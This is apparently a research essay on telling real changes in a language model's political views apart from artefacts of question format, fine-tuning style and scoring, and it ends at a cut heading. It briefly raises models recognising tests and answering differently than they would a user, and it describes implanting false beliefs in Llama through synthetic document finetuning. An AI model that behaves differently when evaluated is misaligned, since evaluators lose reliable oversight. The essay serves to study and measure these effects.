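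The one-way pattern points to a fault in at least one of the formats. The models agreed too readily when given options, disagreed too readily in essays, or both. Such a fault can look like a change in political views. Röttger and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the changes on economic propositions went from left to right. But if answers flip only from agreement to disagreement, the political direction depends on how the test's designers worded the propositions that flipped. A flip to disagreement with "the rich are too highly taxed" counts as a move to the left, but it would count as a move to the right if the statement were "the rich are taxed too little".

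### Wording, order and a way out

Survey researchers have long known that a question and its apparent opposite can get inconsistent answers. In 1940, American pollsters asked one sample whether the United States should forbid public speeches against democracy, and a comparable sample whether it should allow them. Donald Rugg reported in 1941 that 46% would forbid the speeches, but 62% would not allow them. Hans-Jürgen Hippler and Norbert Schwarz later proposed that people with no strong feelings say no to both questions, because forbidding and allowing both sound like taking action.

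Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in the 1970s and still found a gap of roughly twenty points between the two wordings. Both wordings showed that Americans had become much more tolerant of such speeches since 1940. The gap had stayed about the same, so it had little effect on comparisons over time that used the same wording. A pollster who had asked about forbidding in 1940 and allowing in the 1970s would have missed much of the change.

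With plain reversals, an evaluator can estimate how ready a model is to agree. Let *A* be the share of answers that agree with "Immigration should be reduced" and *B* the share that agree with "Immigration should not be reduced". If readiness to agree adds the same amount to both, then

support for a reduction = (*A* + 1 − *B*)/2

readiness to agree = (*A* + *B* − 1)/2

Suppose an older version agrees with the statement 60% of the time and with its reverse 40% of the time. Support is 60% and readiness to agree is zero. The newer version agrees with the statement 75% of the time and with its reverse 55% of the time. Support is still 60%, but readiness to agree has risen to 15 points, which accounts for the whole increase in *A*. This calculation works only if the model interprets the "not" in the reversed statement correctly, so the evaluator should check some of the model's written reasons.

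Shuffling the options uses the same kind of averaging. If a model chooses "reduce" 80% of the time when it is option A and 40% when it is option B, the average is 60%, and position shifts the result by 20 points in either direction. Two options need only two orders, but four options have 24, so evaluators usually test a random sample of them. A rating scale should only be reversed, because a shuffled scale is confusing.

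The wording around the topic can also be slanted. *Templated or fully synthetic?* compared test prompts made by inserting a phrase into a template, such as "What is your opinion on [X]?", with prompts that a language model wrote individually from detailed descriptions. Each method supplied 2,700 prompts on six political topics. On a scale from −2 to 2, GPT 5.4 mini's answers to supposedly neutral prompts averaged 0.48 from the midpoint with templates and 0.07 with model-written prompts.

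Climate change and the war in Ukraine produced 85% of that gap. The phrase for climate change was "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which could easily suggest that a response is needed. The phrase for Ukraine mentioned "the Russian invasion". On neutral prompts for information about climate change, the model scored −1.63 with templates and −0.39 without them, where negative scores mean urgency. An evaluator who stopped using templates between two releases could record a shift of more than a point away from climate urgency even if the model had not changed.

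Human raters found the model-written prompts about as realistic as real ones, but that does not prove the model-written prompts are neutral. Human annotators read a political side into phrases of the same kind as the templates, which is better evidence against the templates. On the other four topics, the two methods gave similar results for neutral prompts, so a template is not always a problem.

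#### What an extra option costs

Adding a "not sure" option should remove guesses, but it may remove real answers too. Opinion questions can't show how many of each it removes, because they have no right answers. *MuSeToM* (Chan, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested an extra option on questions that have right answers. Models read a story and decided whether new evidence had changed a character's belief. In one story, Noor believes that a pitcher holds oat milk and then notices a carton of almond milk nearby. The carton is relevant, but it doesn't show what is in the pitcher, so the right answer is that her belief has not changed.

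The researchers tested two wordings of the question, each with two sets of answer options. The original wording asked whether the event caused the character to change their belief, and a more neutral one asked which option best described whether the belief had changed. The second set of options added one saying that the available information was insufficient to tell. The table shows the share of "changed" answers, averaged over four models.

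| Wording | Options | Sufficient evidence ("changed" is right) | Relevant but insufficient evidence ("changed" is wrong) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Two | 76.7% | 41.7% | 35.0 |
| Original | Three | 59.2% | 35.0% | 24.2 |
| Neutral | Two | 70.8% | 33.3% | 37.5 |
| Neutral | Three | 66.7% | 27.5% | 39.2 |

With the original wording, adding a "not sure" option removed far more right answers than wrong ones, and the models became worse at telling the two kinds of evidence apart. With the neutral wording, it removed about as many of each, and the models became slightly better at telling the evidence apart. An evaluator therefore can't correct for the option by subtracting a fixed effect. The test was small, with 30 stories and one answer per item in each condition, and it asked about a character's belief rather than the model's own position. The results are still a good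 reason to question both versions of a model with and without the option.

### Ratings and choices

Geng and colleagues compared three formats for measuring how far a debate shifts a model's position. The model picked one of two opposing statements, rated its agreement from 0 to 100, and did a task in which its action implied a position, much as choosing a vegan restaurant implies some support for veganism. GPT-5-mini judged which position each action implied. The table shows the changes after ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety questions.

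| Model | Changed side in a forced choice | Average move away from the initial side, on the 0–100 scale | Changed side in a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 29.2 points | 40.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 18.0 points | 23.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 19.1 points | 40.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 13.4 points | 17.8% |

GPT-5 changed the most and GPT-OSS-120B the least in all three formats. Claude looked about as steady as GPT-OSS-120B in the forced choice but changed its actions almost as often as GPT-5. The method of persuasion (facts, shared values or empathy) made a clear difference to GPT-5's and Claude's forced choices and ratings, but no detectable difference in the tasks. The models changed their stated sides mostly in the early rounds of a conversation but kept changing their actions as it went on, so the result depends on when the evaluator asks.

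The paper's abstract describes changes in behaviour as aligned with changes in stated belief, but its results section describes the two as partly misaligned, which fits the numbers better. The numbers are averages over many questions. GPT-5's 54.7% and 40.6% add up to less than 100%, so they could in principle come from entirely different questions. Only a question-by-question comparison would show whether a model that changed its answer also changed its action.

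Ratings and forced choices can disagree for purely arithmetical reasons. A move from 90 to 60 is large but leaves the model on the same side, while a move from 51 to 49 is tiny but switches sides. Geng and colleagues count a move as positive when it goes away from the side where the model started. Their formula gives no direction to an answer that starts at exactly 50, so it cannot measure a move away from the midpoint.

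A task may also measure something other than the model's position. In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, when users asked for a text favouring immigration, the texts sided with them almost completely, averaging within 0.2 points of the end of the scale. This mostly shows that GPT 5.4 mini follows instructions, so a task meant to measure the model's position should let the model choose the side.

The content of a question can change along with its format. In Barmettler's study, the models gave left-leaning answers to questionnaires but cast moderate votes in referendums. A referendum is about a particular law with its own costs and exceptions, and a person with stable principles could give the same mixture of answers. The gap is therefore weak evidence that the models lack political views. When comparing two releases, whether questionnaire answers and votes moved in the same direction would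 be more informative.

### Seven prompts for each post

In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) combined several formats on a large scale. They built WorldPOLL, a set of 4,600 posts from the platform X by about 200 politicians in 23 countries, half from ruling parties and half from the opposition. For each post, a model answered five multiple-choice prompts, which asked whether it was aligned with the post's viewpoint, favoured it, found it compatible with its usual responses, agreed with it and supported it. Each prompt also offered "neutral" and "not sure" as answers. In response to two further prompts, the model wrote a reply to the politician and a comment to accompany the quoted post, and a judge, Gemma-3-27B, labelled both.

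Osman and colleagues then applied an inconsistency filter. They took a stance from the five multiple-choice prompts if at least four of the answers agreed and none was on the opposite side. They compared that stance with those in the reply and the quote comment, and discarded the post if the three included both support and opposition, or if no two matched.

In a test of Gemma-3-12B on 2,000 posts, 1,460 passed the multiple-choice step. The multiple-choice stance matched the reply for 59.8% of these posts and the quote comment for 55.4%, and all three matched for 48.9%. The paper also gives 75.8% for multiple choice and quote comments, which contradicts the 55.4%. The 75.8% almost certainly belongs to the reply and the quote comment, the only pair without a figure. These two formats have a lot in common, including the judge and an instruction to express a clear opinion.

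That instruction affects which posts pass the filter. If a model chooses "neutral" in all five multiple-choice prompts but writes a supportive reply and a supportive comment, the post stays in because two methods share a stance. Osman and colleagues report that few neutral stances were consistent across methods, and their prompts are probably part of the reason.

Posts from rival parties are a rough form of reversed wording, because a model with a political preference should not support both sides equally. GPT-5.6 Luna consistently supported 4 and opposed 17 of the 100 posts from Russia's ruling party, while it consistently supported 42 and opposed 2 from the Russian opposition. An Israeli model, DictaLM, never consistently opposed any group in the five countries for which the paper gives results, which looks more like a readiness to agree than a political position.

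#### What the disagreements contained

To find out why the methods disagreed, two annotators assessed the multiple-choice answers, the reply and the quote comment in each of 30 cases, for a total of 90 assessments. They found 22 weakly expressed stances, 10 answers that missed the post's main point, 9 claims that there was too little information and 5 refusals, all in the multiple-choice format. They attributed only 3 labels to judge error. Some answers may have had more than one of these faults.

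Osman and colleagues conclude, probably rightly, that weak expression is a more common cause of disagreement than judge error. But the 22 weak stances could fall in anywhere from 8 to 22 of the 30 cases, so the audit does not show how many disagreements they explain. The judge may also have made more errors than the audit suggests. It was wrong on 5% of the 60 written answers, the only ones it read, while an earlier human check had found it wrong on 11 of 70, or 16%. The 30 cases came from the six most common patterns of disagreement, and Osman and colleagues do not claim that they are a random sample.

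#### Before and after instruction tuning

In the same study, Osman and colleagues gave the five multiple-choice prompts to three base models, which had only been pre-trained, and to the versions their developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. This before-and-after comparison needs no judge. The table gives each base model's result, followed by the tuned version's.

| Model | Neutral answers | Agreement across prompts | Agreement without "neutral" and "not sure" |
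|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 3.1% → 22.1% | 60.8% → 49.5% | 67.8% → 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% → 11.4% | 56.9% → 61.7% | 70.1% → 73.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.1% → 16.2% | 56.5% → 54.2% | 63.0% → 70.3% |

When all answers are counted, tuning made Gemma's political answers much less consistent across prompts. When "neutral" and "not sure" are excluded, agreement hardly changed, so the drop came from cases where some prompts got one of those two answers and others got a side. For Qwen, tuning moved the two measures of agreement in opposite directions.

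Leaving out neutral answers creates the same selection problem as leaving out refusals, because tuning may have made the model neutral on exactly the posts where it used to contradict itself. Agreement between prompts also doesn't measure which side the model takes, so a model that supported a post under all five prompts before tuning and opposed it under all five afterwards would score perfectly both times.

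### Is there a view to change?

Researchers disagree about what this much variation means. Some argue that a model whose answer depends on how a question is asked has no view that could change, so comparing two versions of the model measures only the effect of how the questions are asked. Röttger and colleagues refer to this idea with the "spinning arrow" in their paper's title, but their own position is more moderate. They found that models gave the same answer on some propositions however they asked, while answers on others looked like draws from a range of opinions. They recommend limiting claims about a model's opinions to the setting in which it was tested.

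The other account is that much of the variation comes from weak expression or from scoring. Osman and colleagues argue that disagreement between methods doesn't necessarily mean the underlying stance is unstable. Hua and colleagues found that much of the apparent instability on questions with right answers came from rigid scoring.

If models have no views, they should often support a position in one format and oppose it in another, on all sorts of questions and in no consistent direction. If answers vary mostly because models express their views weakly in some formats, a model whose answer changes should usually take a side in one format and be neutral in another, and should rarely contradict itself.

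Neutral answers account for all of Gemma's loss of agreement after tuning, which is consistent with the model expressing its views weakly. But even with neutral answers excluded, agreement stayed near 68%, so contradictions were not rare. GPT-4 also labelled answers too accurately for scoring errors to explain the 19 and 23 propositions on which Röttger and colleagues' models changed sides. Small changes of wording also made models change sides. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the question asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when it asked for its "view". Across ten such wordings, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 propositions and Mistral on 14.

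However, these contradictions were concentrated in a subset of the propositions, and the changes between multiple choice and free text all went one way, which is not the pattern that the "no view" account predicts. More likely, each format pushes answers in some direction, but changes which side the model takes only where its leaning is weak. In the threshold model described earlier, the format would shift the cut-offs, which would matter for leanings near zero and hardly at all for strong ones.

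The experiments may also exaggerate the contradictions. Röttger and colleagues, like Osman and colleagues, set the temperature to zero, so they recorded only the model's most likely answer. A new wording that lowers the probability of "agree" from 51% to 49% then looks the same as one that lowers it from 99% to 1%. Sampling many answers at a higher temperature would show the difference between these two cases.

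Both accounts are too general. Models seem to have stable views on some questions and not on others, and the evaluator has to find out which is which. If swapping in a synonym reverses a model's answer, the model has no stable view on that question, even if its probabilities lean slightly to one side. The problem also occurs in newer models. Röttger and colleagues tested models from 2023, but GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 model, took a consistent side on only 21 of the 100 posts from Russia's ruling party. Some of this inconsistency is probably due to the posts, which are often vague or depend on missing context.

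A before-and-after comparison should include questions on which one or both versions are inconsistent, because an update can give a model a stable view where it had none, or remove one that it had. The comparison should sort each version's results into support, opposition, consistent neutrality and no stable stance, and report how many questions moved from each category to each of the others.

### Combining the formats

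The result of a majority vote across formats depends on how many prompts of each format the evaluator includes. In the test of Gemma-3-12B, the reply and the quote comment apparently agreed with each other but not with the multiple-choice stance on 393 of the 1,460 posts (27%). On those posts, the written stance would win a vote among the three methods by two to one but lose a vote among the seven prompts, because at least four of the five multiple-choice prompts agreed.

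Taking a majority vote across formats is most misleading when several of them share a distortion. Suppose an evaluation uses five multiple-choice prompts, an open-ended question and a task. If an update makes the model more likely to agree, its answers to all five multiple-choice prompts may move towards support while its responses to the other two stay the same. The vote would be five to two for a change of view, even though the same tendency to agree caused all five shifts.

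Averaging has the same weakness. Suppose the distortions in *n* formats each have variance σ², and any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

σ²·(1 + (*n* − 1)·ρ)/*n*

Averaging the results of five similar prompts with a correlation of 0.8 leaves 84% of the variance of a single prompt, while averaging two formats with unrelated distortions leaves 50% and takes fewer than half as many prompts.

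Evaluators should group formats by the faults they are likely to share. For the immigration question, one group could contain forced choices with both wordings and both option orders, another open-ended questions with refusals labelled separately, and a third tasks. The evaluator calculates the change between versions for each question in each format, averages within each group, and compares the direction of change across groups. If the directions differ, the evaluator can use the pattern to decide what to check.

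| What moves after an update | Likely explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| All three groups, in the same direction | A change of view | Whether it holds question by question |
| Agreement with a statement and with its reverse, both upwards | Readiness to agree | The average of the two wordings |
| Forced choices only | A preference for certain options, or a small change in leaning | Both option orders, with many samples |
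| Open-ended answers only | Fewer refusals, a new tone or judge errors | Engagement rates and human labels |
| Stated positions but not tasks | A new way of talking about the topic, or a task that other considerations decide | A task with fewer other considerations |

Requiring a shift in all three groups is a strict test. A model's leaning may shift enough to change a forced choice but not enough to appear in a free answer, so a shift in only one group is a reason to collect more answers before ruling out a change of view.

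A shift in all three groups can also mislead if every format has the same fault. For example, a model may recognise a test and answer differently than it would answer a user. In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, three language models ranked prompts by how likely a real person was to have typed them. The models agreed with one another much more than three human raters did, and ranked templated prompts last more clearly than the raters did. The experiment did not show that recognising a test changes a model's answers. If it does, answers to questionnaires, rating scales and artificial tasks could all shift together when a newer version is better at recognising tests. Adding more formats of that kind would not reveal the problem, but prompts that resemble ordinary requests might.

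## Control runs that change the format but not the content

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 1,000 short, confident answers that argue for lower immigration, and the share of the model's answers that support a reduction rises from 40% to 65%. There are at least three possible causes. The model may have adopted the position those answers argue for. It may have learned to answer briefly and confidently, so it declines to answer less often. Or the extra training may have weakened an earlier habit, such as caution about politics, which training on almost any text might do. All three could have contributed in the same run, and the 25-point rise doesn't show how much each did. To find out, the evaluator needs control runs, which repeat the comparison with one of the causes removed.

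### Neutral text, and the new style on another subject

One control is to fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on neutral text. The number and length of the examples, the training settings, the test questions and the judge should all match the main run. A second control is to fine-tune another copy on short, confident answers about something unrelated, such as cooking. The results in the table are invented.

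| Training texts | Support afterwards | Rise from 40% | What could have caused the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | 44% | 4 points | Further training |
| Short, confident answers about cooking | 55% | 15 points | Further training and style |
| Short, confident answers for lower immigration | 65% | 25 points | Further training, style and position |

Economists call the next step difference-in-differences. If *T* is the score in the main run, *C* the score in the control run, and 0 and 1 stand for before and after, then

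effect of the main run's extra ingredient = (*T*₁ − *T*₀) − (*C*₁ − *C*₀)

Subtracting the neutral control's 4 points from 25 leaves 21 points, which still include the effect of style. Subtracting the cooking control's 15 points leaves 10, a better estimate of what the position expressed in the texts contributed.

The style control is worth running because a learned way of answering can spread well beyond the subject of the training data. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model on the answer letters for one survey topic. The model's alignment with the survey answers improved on nearly every other topic, but its free-form answers showed no discernible difference.

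Both runs start from the same model, so *T*₀ and *C*₀ are equal and the formula reduces to 65 − 55. The full formula is needed when the starting levels differ, as they do in *Small edits, large models* (2026). Fine-tuning on text about animal welfare lowered a model's perplexity on such text from 11.9 to 8.4 (lower perplexity means better prediction) and raised it on control text from 15.5 to 16.1. The difference-in-differences is −3.5 − 0.6 = −4.1, so the improvement was specific to the subject. This does not show a change of stance, since a model can become better at predicting an argument without adopting it.

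The method assumes that the main run would have changed as much as the control run if its texts had not contained the position. Economists call this assumption parallel trends, and they can partly test it by comparing the two groups before either receives the treatment. *Using did_multiplegt_dyn to Estimate Event-Study Effects in Complex Designs* (2025), a guide to a statistics program, calls such comparisons placebos. With fine-tuned models, an evaluator can instead ask questions that neither set of texts should affect. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) asked models fine-tuned on economics unrelated questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, and the answers barely changed.

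A badly chosen comparison group can produce an entire measured effect. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compared American and Chinese models on political prompts and on other harmful prompts of similar severity. The difference-in-differences was 18.4 percentage points with four models from each country, but −0.9 without the two most permissive American models.

### Political test scores after neutral and political training

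Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) included neutral controls in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, a short IJCNLP paper. They fine-tuned four open models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Falcon 3 7B and Gemma 3 4B) separately on each of eight datasets, a neutral one and a political one for each of four tasks.

| Task | Neutral data | Political data |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Film reviews | News articles labelled by political leaning |
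| Conversation | General conversations | American voters talking with language models about politics |
| Question answering | Mathematics problems | Political question-and-answer sessions |
| Summarisation | Scientific papers | Political news |

Every version then took the Political Compass Test under ten prompt wordings and eight combinations of sampling settings, which gave 2,693 usable results. The test produces a social score and an economic score, each from −10 to 10.

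Neutral and political data moved the scores about equally often. The detailed results cover 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task, or 30 scores. Of these, 25 shifted significantly from the original model's score after neutral training and 21 after political training, in the statistical sense. The paper's summary table differs from the detailed results in two entries. The average size of the shift was 1.0 points after neutral training and 1.1 after political training. The largest shift, 4.3 points on Mistral's economic score, followed training on summaries of scientific papers.

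Kamal and colleagues conclude that the political content of the training data makes no difference to the outcome. They point out that people don't change their answers after reading mathematical formulae but models do, which is a reason to doubt that the Political Compass Test measures a model's leanings. They found similar results with another questionnaire, 8 Values.

The doubt about the test is well founded, but the data don't fully support the conclusion about content, because two runs can shift a score equally far in opposite directions. Llama's social score moved by 0.8 points after the general conversations and by 1.5 points the other way after the political ones, and both count as significant shifts. *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (2025) distinguishes comparing the results of two hypothesis tests from testing the difference directly, and this question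 needs the direct test. The appendix by Kamal and colleagues reports one. The neutral and political versions differed significantly from each other on 25 of the 30 scores, by 1.4 points on average, which is more than either kind differed from the original model.

Political content may explain that gap, but the paired datasets also differ in style and length. Chance could contribute too, because each version comes from a single training run. The researchers repeated the training on one dataset with three random seeds, but the comparison they report covers summary quality, not political scores.

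The study gave every version the same prompts and sampling settings, so a change in either cannot have caused the shifts. The cause could still be a learned habit of answering, such as agreeing more readily, which a model could pick up from film reviews or mathematics problems as easily as from political news.

### The opposite position in the same style

A mirrored control addresses the problem of mismatched datasets. The evaluator rewrites each training answer to argue for higher immigration in the same tone and at the same length, then fine-tunes another copy of the model on the result. Suppose the position in the texts moves the score by *c* in one run and by −*c* in the other, while everything the two runs have in common moves it by *k*. If the changes in the two runs are Δ₁ and Δ₂, then

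*c* = (Δ₁ − Δ₂)/2  and  *k* = (Δ₁ + Δ₂)/2

In the invented example, the mirrored run might end at 45%. Training on arguments for *more* immigration would then have raised support for *less* immigration by five points. The formulas give *c* = (25 − 5)/2 = 10 and *k* = (25 + 5)/2 = 15, the same split as in the cooking control.

Graham and colleagues used this design with GPT-4.1. They fine-tuned it on either right-leaning or left-leaning answers to the same 200 economics questions, all in dry academic prose, and tested the resulting models on other subjects such as criminal justice. On a scale where positive numbers mean left, the average shift was 0.17 after left-leaning training and −0.19 after right-leaning training. This gives *c* = 0.18 and *k* = −0.01, so effects common to both runs contributed almost nothing to the average shift. A forced-choice version without a judge showed the same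 pattern.

The calculation assumes that both positions have equally strong effects on the model's answers. If earlier training makes a model less responsive to one of them, *k* includes part of that difference.

#### Coastal and southern sports teams

In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), Terry fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on about a hundred examples of one question, "What's your favorite sports team?". One version learned to name teams from coastal states, and the other learned to name teams from the American South. Terry expected the coastal version to become more liberal and the southern one more conservative, and tested this with nine questions, chosen in advance, that asked for a rating from 0 to 9 on subjects such as abortion, immigration and the two main parties. Nearly all of the effect on the ratings was common to both versions.

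The original model put over 95% of its probability on a single digit for eight of the nine questions. Both fine-tuned versions spread it over more digits, sometimes around a different centre, and their distributions were mostly similar to each other. Both gave answers more favourable to gun rights than the original model's, which is a conservative shift, but also more favourable to abortion. If Terry had trained only the southern version, its shift on gun rights would have seemed to confirm the hypothesis.

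Terry suggests that the models may have learned simply to express opinions, since every training example did so and the original model usually denies having any. The wider spread of ratings may also lower the average by itself, because if a model nearly always answers 9, moving probability to other digits can only bring the average down. The models' explanations for their ratings fit this account. After rating its support for gay marriage at 1, the southern version sometimes defended the rating, but at other times it wrote that the answer should have been 9 or called marriage equality a basic human right.

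Both runs shifted in the same way, so the choice between coastal and southern teams did not cause the shift, and one-digit answers cannot hedge or vary in length. But the study has no neutral run, so the shift could still come from a new willingness to give opinions, a habit of very short answers or a general loss of coherence. Fine-tuning on a hundred one-line facts, such as the capitals of countries, would show whether short answers alone are enough to cause it.

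#### Opposite beliefs about oneself

In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) used both opposite pairs of beliefs and neutral runs. The pairs were worthless and worthy, unlovable and lovable, and incapable and capable. GPT-4o wrote short first-person reactions to the same everyday events, such as a late bus, from the standpoint of each belief and from a neutral one. The researchers fine-tuned ten models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on about 340 reactions per belief, and repeated the training with three random seeds for four of the models.

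The main test used 60 items of kinds not covered by the training questions, such as how a person copes with an event or explains it. Each item offered six replies, one per belief, and the reply with the highest average log-probability per token counted as the model's choice. Across the six beliefs, the share of choices that matched the trained belief rose from 16.7% (chance) to between 31% and 41%, depending on the model. Results were similar across seeds.

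Three of the models also had neutral runs, which raised the share of "worthy" replies by 14 to 24 points. A comparison with only the original model would have included that rise in the measured effect of the "worthy" texts, which added a further 5 to 17 points. The average over all six beliefs can't show the effect of a neutral run, because the model chooses one reply per item. Any increase for one belief is offset by decreases for others, so the changes sum to zero.

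The paired runs also differed on factual questions. Models trained on "incapable" reactions gave "I don't know" a probability 7 to 16 percentage points higher than models trained on "capable" ones. Without that option, both groups answered about the same number of questions correctly. In an opinion survey, a difference like this would appear as a change in the engagement rate, even though the training texts contained no opinions on the survey's topics.

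Wu and colleagues then changed the format of the training data while keeping the sentences the same. The shift in Llama 3.1 8B fell from 22.0 to 16.5 points when the reactions appeared as another person's thoughts, and to 11.2 points when they appeared as examples on a therapy worksheet. The content therefore had an effect in every format, but up to half of the shift depended on the format.

The researchers also put the belief in a prompt, with no fine-tuning. The most effective of five prompts moved choices by 7 to 21 points, depending on the model, and prompts reproduced the behavioural effects in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. Most of these effects therefore don't require a change to the weights. The comparison somewhat favours prompting, because they picked the best prompt for each model afterwards, and the longer prompts named some of the patterns the questionnaire measures.

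These controls rule out a general effect of fine-tuning and any style effect shared by all six sets of reactions. Refusals, hedges and judge errors can't explain the questionnaire results either, since the models wrote no text. A preference for certain wordings is still possible. The researchers also scored each reply after the prompt "Say something." alone and subtracted that score from the main one. In Llama 3.1 8B, this left only 6.1 points of the shift, and the trained belief hardly stood out from the other two beliefs of the same kind, positive or negative. Wu and colleagues infer that the belief had little to do with the particular situation. A habit of producing a certain kind of sentence, whatever the question, would give the same result.

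### Old and new models under old and new instructions

An outside evaluator usually can't repeat a developer's training, but can have both the older and newer versions of a model answer every question under two instructions. The old instruction asks for the older version's usual format, perhaps a paragraph of background before the conclusion. The new instruction asks for the newer version's format, with the conclusion in the first sentence. The table shows invented figures for the share of answers that support reducing immigration.

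| | Old instruction | New instruction | Effect of the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 52% | 12 points |
| New model | 46% | 70% | 24 points |
| Effect of the model | 6 points | 18 points | |

A before-and-after comparison would compare the old model in its old format with the new model in its new format and find a rise of 30 points. The average effect of changing the model is (6 + 18)/2 = 12 points, and the average effect of changing the format is (12 + 24)/2 = 18 points. These add up to the 30 points, so more than half of the apparent change comes from the format.

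The interaction is the difference between the two effects of the model, 18 − 6 = 12 points. The size of the change therefore depends on how the models answer, and the average effect, also 12 points, describes neither column. The new model may follow the new instruction more faithfully than the old model does, or its view may have changed and long paragraphs of background tend to hide the change. To choose between these explanations, the evaluator can read answers from all four cells and fill in the table twice more, once with the engagement rate and once with support among answers that take a side.

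Some interactions appear only because the results are expressed as percentages. A rise from 50% to 60% and one from 90% to 93% differ in percentage points, but both multiply the odds by about 1.5. If the new model supports a reduction more than the old one under one instruction and less under the other, no change of scale will remove the interaction. An estimate of the interaction is also noisier than the two averages, so it needs more answers.

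Kamal and colleagues tested whether the measured effect of fine-tuning varied across their ten prompt wordings. It varied significantly on both scores for Gemma and Mistral, but they found no significant variation for Llama or Falcon.

The weakness of the crossed design is that an instruction about style can also change the model's stance. When Isley and colleagues told Claude and Gemini to be more receptive, the models also became more lenient with the user. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) gave two models a system prompt asking for warmth. When users stated a false belief, error rates rose by up to 14 percentage points in one model and 12 in the other. If the old instruction changes the new model's stance, part of that change will appear in the table as an effect of format.

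Running the instruction by itself shows how much it shifts the model's stance. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a dialogue that opened with a framing prompt, the framing prompt alone, and a single sentence about identity. Scores on all four scales of one questionnaire were lowest with the sentence, higher with the framing prompt, and highest with the dialogue, so the framing prompt accounted for part of the dialogue's effect. An evaluator can also test several versions of the old-style instruction. If the model's stance differs between versions, the instruction changes more than the style.

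### When the style carries content

Fine-tuning a model on a style can also change the substance of its answers. Ibrahim and colleagues rewrote the answers in 1,617 real conversations to be warmer while keeping their content, and fine-tuned five models on them. The models became 7.4 percentage points more likely to give a wrong answer. The researchers also fine-tuned two of the models on colder rewrites of the same conversations, and the change in errors ranged from a rise of 3 points to a fall of 13. This suggests that the likely cause was warmth rather than fine-tuning in general.

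Graham and colleagues rewrote accurate advice on food safety in the tone of a wellness magazine. GPT-4.1's score for credulity about health rose from 0.10 to 0.59 after training on it. The score also rose from 0.34 to 0.61 on questions meant as a negative control. Their economics data had a similar problem, because the "balanced" answers moved the model to the right of where it started.

Shuffling training examples can remove their content while keeping their form. *Form, Not Content?* (2026), a study of code repair, trained placebo models on examples with the pairings shuffled, which left nothing useful to learn about fixing errors. Shuffling would not remove opinions, because an answer that favours lower immigration still favours it when paired with the wrong question. The style control therefore needs a different subject, and even cooking advice may have political associations if it sounds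 like a particular sort of person.

A control run can show which part of the training data caused a shift, but not whether the shift is a change of view. In the invented example, 15 points came from style and further training. The model may only be declining less often, but a confident tone might also have made it more favourable to restrictions, as warmth made other models more willing to accept false beliefs. If it did, subtracting those points would remove part of a real change. It therefore helps to test the control versions with the same range of question formats as the main one. If the cooking version supports a reduction only in forced choices, it has probably picked up a habit of answering. If it also does so in essays and tasks, the style has probably changed its view.

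## Testing a changed answer by its consequences, under challenge and inside the model

A change of view should affect more than the answer to the question. If a model has come to favour lower immigration, it should tend to recommend fewer visas when drafting a plan for a fictional country, and it should usually still favour a reduction after a user objects. If it has only learned to answer with fewer caveats, those other outputs should change little.

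Philosophers have used the same idea to say what a belief is. Daniel Dennett argued in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) that a system has a belief if attributing that belief, along with others, reliably predicts what the system does. On this account, one answer is weak evidence and a broad pattern of behaviour is strong evidence. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein look inside the model instead. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), they propose four conditions that an internal representation should meet before anyone treats it as a belief:

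- Accuracy: it mostly matches the truth on subjects where the model is well informed.
- Coherence: it does not mark both a claim and its negation as true.
- Uniformity: it works the same way across different subjects.
- Use: the model's outputs depend on it.

### Implanting a claim on purpose

An evaluator who compares two releases does not know whether the model's view has changed, and so cannot tell whether a test for such a change works. Researchers can avoid this problem by implanting a claim themselves. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) took 24 false facts at four levels of plausibility and implanted them one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B. They then measured belief depth, which is how much an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from pre-training.

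| Grade | Example of an implanted claim | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | News in the training data |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
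| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training data end. In the gravity example, doubling the distance between two bodies would reduce the force to an eighth, whereas in real physics it reduces it to a quarter. Another implanted claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

The researchers compared three ways of implanting a claim. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 system prompts meant to be as convincing as possible and used the most effective one. Mechanistic editing changes selected weights directly. The method they chose, AlphaEdit, treats part of the network as a lookup table and replaces the entry linked to a subject, for example changing 350°F to 450°F. It handles only short statements, so they broke each claim into single sentences.

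Synthetic document finetuning starts from a description of a world in which the claim is true, with background and consequences. A language model planned many kinds of document that could exist in that world, such as news articles and textbooks, and wrote 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. The researchers trained Llama to predict the text of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Each synthetic document began with a tag that the training did not teach Llama to produce. The tag and the web pages made Llama less likely to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.

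### Tasks and indirect questions

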